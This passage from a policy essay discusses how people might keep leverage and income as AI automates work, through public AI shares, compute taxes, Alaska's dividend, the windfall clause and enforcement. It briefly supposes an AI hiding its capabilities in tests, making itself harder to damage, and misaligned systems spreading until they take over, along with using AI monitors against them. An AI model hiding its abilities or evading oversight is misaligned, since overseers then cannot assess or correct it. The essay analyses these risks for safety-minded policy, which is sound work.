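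Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways a state depends on its citizens. A government funded by taxes on its people benefits when they are educated and productive. Police officers and soldiers come from the population and can refuse orders. Officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI could weaken all these forms of dependence if it generated most tax revenue, did the work of police and soldiers, and drafted and interpreted laws. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and governments would worry about falling behind their rivals.

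Oil states offer a partial test. Governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its people have shared the proceeds through a public fund. Some Gulf monarchies built generous welfare states after threats of revolt. Strong institutions or the threat of an uprising can therefore protect people, although automated policing might remove that threat.

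Most rich countries are still far from this position. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only about 12 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, people will keep much of their leverage and need a guarantee less.

### What would people earn?

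Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of valuable work and computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which does not. In this scenario, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Nobody doing either kind of work can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do it. If the computing needed to replace an accountant cost $30,000 a year, no employer would pay an accountant more than $30,000 a year.

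Wages would not fall to zero, because computing power would still be scarce. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, although wages in some occupations could fall. If total wages were lower, workers could do better in a zone without AI, where they would produce as they do now. This argument assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources. If AI companies outbid people for land and energy, the zone might be unaffordable. Restrepo thinks this risk is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of both.

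Labor's share of total income would still approach zero, because computing power would grow without limit, but this could take some time. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and the world's computers at about 10²¹, the latter based on an estimate from early 2023. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the computers. If computing power doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to catch up. But many jobs may need far less computing than a whole brain, so their wages could be affected much earlier.

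Workers could lose their leverage even if wages held up, because a general strike would achieve very little once work was fully automated. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that after full automation "we would not be missed."

People might also lose leverage at different times. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, wages adjust gradually. If automation is instead limited by the lack of better algorithms, each advance could suddenly cut pay in one occupation while people in others still earn a premium. Those still earning the premium might see little reason to join a campaign for guarantees.

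### Could jobs, votes or property replace leverage?

Many people would probably still prefer a human teacher or therapist. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive if a computer could do the job far better. Even if it survived, the preference would give teachers leverage only while parents could afford to pay them or the government had a reason to.

Votes are a better reason to think people could keep some bargaining power without work. Pensioners in rich democracies receive large public payments although few of them work, and politicians are reluctant to cut those payments because pensioners vote. But younger people also support pensions because they expect to draw one, and their work pays for the system. Votes alone may not be enough in a country where hardly anyone works. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less as politicians rely on AI to advise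 them and write laws. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing politicians and voters.

Property would matter more, because most income would go to whoever owned the computers. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues for spreading ownership for this reason. But many people own few shares or none, and shareholders need courts that will protect their claims.

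### When does being needed protect people?

Mohseni examines whether people could stay as well off as they were before AI if the AI needed them but did not care about them. In his model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, which can then also describe citizens bargaining with the owners of AI.

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive. People then need a share of 0.25 to live as well as before. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them. An AI that did not care about people would give them at most 1 − θ, which is what their cooperation adds. A deal that keeps people as well off as before is therefore possible if θ is 0.6, since the AI would give them as much as 0.4, but not if θ is 0.8, since it would give them at most 0.2.

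People also have leverage if they can do damage when bargaining fails. If γ is this damage as a fraction of the AI's potential output, the limit on what the AI would give them rises to 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, the limit is 0.3, which is again enough. But if the AI became ten times as productive and people could do no more damage than before, γ would fall to 0.01 and the limit to 0.21. Even where the threat worked, the AI would do better without people, so it would have reason to make itself harder to damage.

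Being needed does not guarantee a good bargain either. A party with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or to stop them from refusing the deal, whichever is more. Both amounts can be less than people had before AI.

### Why commit early?

Mohseni also considers a two-period transition in which people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI after the first period. They do so if they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off, even when some division of the gains would benefit both sides. The workers in the earlier two-period example refused machines for the same reason. A binding promise would remove the reason to halt, but the two sides have to bargain over that promise too, and people can get better terms while they can still stop the transition.

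In practice, it would be hard for humanity to halt AI together, because any country or company that continued while the others stopped would gain an advantage. People would also have to recognize when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI would benefit from hiding its abilities in tests, whatever its goals. Mohseni therefore recommends also monitoring how much AI still depends on people for labor, chips and power.

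### Who gets paid?

Even an AI that needs human help pays only the people it cannot replace with other people. If several groups offer the same input, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A coalition that controls the whole supply can prevent this, as the Pacific Coast dockworkers' union did by bargaining for every port. Mohseni calls this control a chokepoint. In one computed example, a small elite that controls computing stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of human help, while everyone else reaches the point of needing the AI to care about them much earlier.

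*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a coalition of journalists, researchers, artists and other information producers. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Joint bargaining could raise the price, but the members would need protection from antitrust law and a way to stop AI companies from getting their work elsewhere. They would also bargain mainly over new work, since AI companies have already trained on much of what exists.

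Mohseni's conclusions depend on different assumptions.

| Conclusion | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Exchange eventually stops protecting people | AI becomes more independent, and people can do less damage relative to what it produces |
| People end up worse off than before AI | They lose something if bargaining fails, for example because AI outbids them for land |
| Highly capable AI must care about people almost perfectly | The AI's use for more resources outgrows people's needs without limit |
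| AI that does not care about people spreads | Systems that keep more resources multiply faster, and penalties are too weak to stop them |
| Competing groups gain nothing from being needed | The AI can get the same input from any of them |

Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people but does not prove it. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, workers' leverage might never disappear. If an AI's goals were limited, or economic growth made people very cheap to support, people could do well without near-perfect alignment. The case for early commitment requires only that people expect to be weaker later and can still stop or delay the transition.

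### Public shares in AI companies

A public wealth fund could give citizens income from AI after their work has lost its value. OpenAI proposed one on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, The Decoder reports. Tech Policy Press criticized the fund's mechanisms as vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

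In June, President Trump planned to talk to AI companies about public shareholdings. He had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for the new plan.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more ambitious bill on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The threshold for the tax would be $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful to the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

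Sanders expects the fund to pay out 5 percent a year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a stake of only 5 percent in leading AI companies, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). At Sanders's valuations and payout rate, that stake would pay about $100 a person each year.

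AI companies might not pay dividends that large. Zuckerman (2026) notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic are struggling to become profitable. If the fund had to sell 5 percent of its remaining shares each year to pay citizens, it would lose more than half of its shares and their votes within 14 years. It could pay less and keep its votes, but people who had lost their jobs might need the money immediately.

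Zuckerman also suggests that the companies may want public investment as insurance against regulation. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money by restricting it, which could make Sanders's commission less willing to use its votes. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies differ from the industries that usually support sovereign wealth funds. One difference is that AI companies, unlike oil fields, can move abroad.

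*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69 percent of people surveyed supported transferring half of big AI companies' stock to a public fund. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. Voters may have their best chance of winning such a fund while they still work and pay taxes.

A later government can also easily redirect a government-owned fund. Shares registered to individual citizens would have stronger protection, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. But people who need cash may sell their shares early. Many Russians did so with the vouchers they received when the state privatized industry in the 1990s.

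### Taxes on computing and AI profits

The government could tax computing without owning AI companies. Restrepo suggests redistributing income from computing through a universal payment, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. A tax on computing would resemble the Atlantic dockworkers' royalty on containers. Inflation reduced the value of that royalty because it was a fixed number of dollars, so legislators could set the tax as a percentage instead. But companies could move their computers to countries with lower taxes.

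Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. The tax could therefore pay for a guarantee while weakening the government's reason to keep it. Writing the payment into a constitution would make it harder to repeal, but the wording would have to protect the payment as well as the fund behind it.

### What happened to Alaska's dividend?

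Alaska has tested this arrangement with oil. A constitutional amendment in 1976 created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. An ordinary law provides for an annual dividend to nearly every resident. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000.

Alaska's dividend was popular. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But the state had abolished its income tax in 1980, and it had a large deficit when oil prices fell in the mid-2010s. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend law could not commit the fund's earnings in advance and that the legislature had to approve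 the money each year.

Legislators have since set the dividend in the annual budget instead of following the old formula. It reached $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, but fell to $1,000 in 2025. The 1982 dividend was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much then. The fund was worth over $80 billion.

Alaska's constitution protected the fund's principal, but only an ordinary law protected the dividend. Alaskans could still vote, but their elected representatives had to choose between the dividend, public services and new taxes, and some residents preferred the services. AI dividends could face the same competition even in a healthy democracy. A constitutional rule could reserve part of the fund's earnings for citizens, although it would leave less money for emergencies.

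### The windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap

AI companies could also commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinary profits. Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers proposed such a binding promise, the windfall clause, in 2020. It might apply to profits above 1 percent of world output, or about $1 trillion a year, which is far more than any company has ever earned. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing, so it may agree early. But by the time it owed the money, it would be rich enough to fight the promise in court or move its profits to another company.

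OpenAI made a somewhat similar promise in 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. The nonprofit may have gained from this, because under the cap it would have received money only if profits became enormous. It also had outside protection from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring and did obtain conditions. Still, the original promise lasted only six years and ended before the profits it was meant to share had arrived.

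### What have AI laboratory staff obtained?

The people who build AI are a small group with considerable leverage. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days. The employees used the threat to restore him and did not use it to seek a guarantee for the public.

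Google's employees won a promise about how the company would use AI, but they had no contract that let them enforce it. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage. Google let its contract for the project lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. That spring, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of the company's military work.

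Staff have also sought the right to speak out. In May 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI released former employees from agreements that barred them from disparaging the company. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. This protection does not depend on the employees' leverage at work, though the legislature could repeal it.

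These campaigns have mostly concerned military use, safety and free speech, rather than jobs or sharing the profits. Many employees own shares in their companies, so they could benefit from automation even if it eliminated their own jobs. That gives them better protection than most workers, but less reason to bargain for anyone else. Their leverage may not last long, because the laboratories are trying to automate AI research.

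### Who enforces the promise once enforcement is automated?

Every guarantee discussed so far depends on people who can enforce it. A court can order a company to pay, but officials have to carry out the order if the company refuses. If the government breaks its promise, citizens can protest, and police and soldiers can refuse to suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated surveillance and security forces could remove these checks. A right might then remain in the constitution with no one able to enforce it.

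Mohseni argues that a law can still protect people after they have lost their leverage, but only if whoever enforces it cares about them or has built-in limits. If an AI enforces the law, the main question becomes whether that AI is aligned. If a few people control the AI, everyone else depends on them.

Using AI systems to monitor one another would help only if bad systems lose more from being caught than they gain by misbehaving. Suppose a well-behaved system leaves people 25 percent of its resources and a badly behaved one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the bad systems and confiscate 80 percent of their resources, a bad system loses 40 percent on average. That is more than the 25 percent it gains by leaving people nothing, so bad systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, they become less reliable as bad systems spread. In Mohseni's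 formula, bad systems take over once they make up more than 37.5 percent of the population. He therefore recommends monitors from outside that population.

Governments could also keep people in the police, the army and the courts, and give several institutions separate control over AI systems and their power supply. These safeguards would be slower and more expensive than full automation, and a government that feared a rival's automated army might abandon them. A promise to keep human soldiers also needs enforcement, but a breach would be visible as soon as the government began replacing them, while many soldiers could still refuse to cooperate. A broken promise of income might not be discovered until decades later, when nobody could still refuse.
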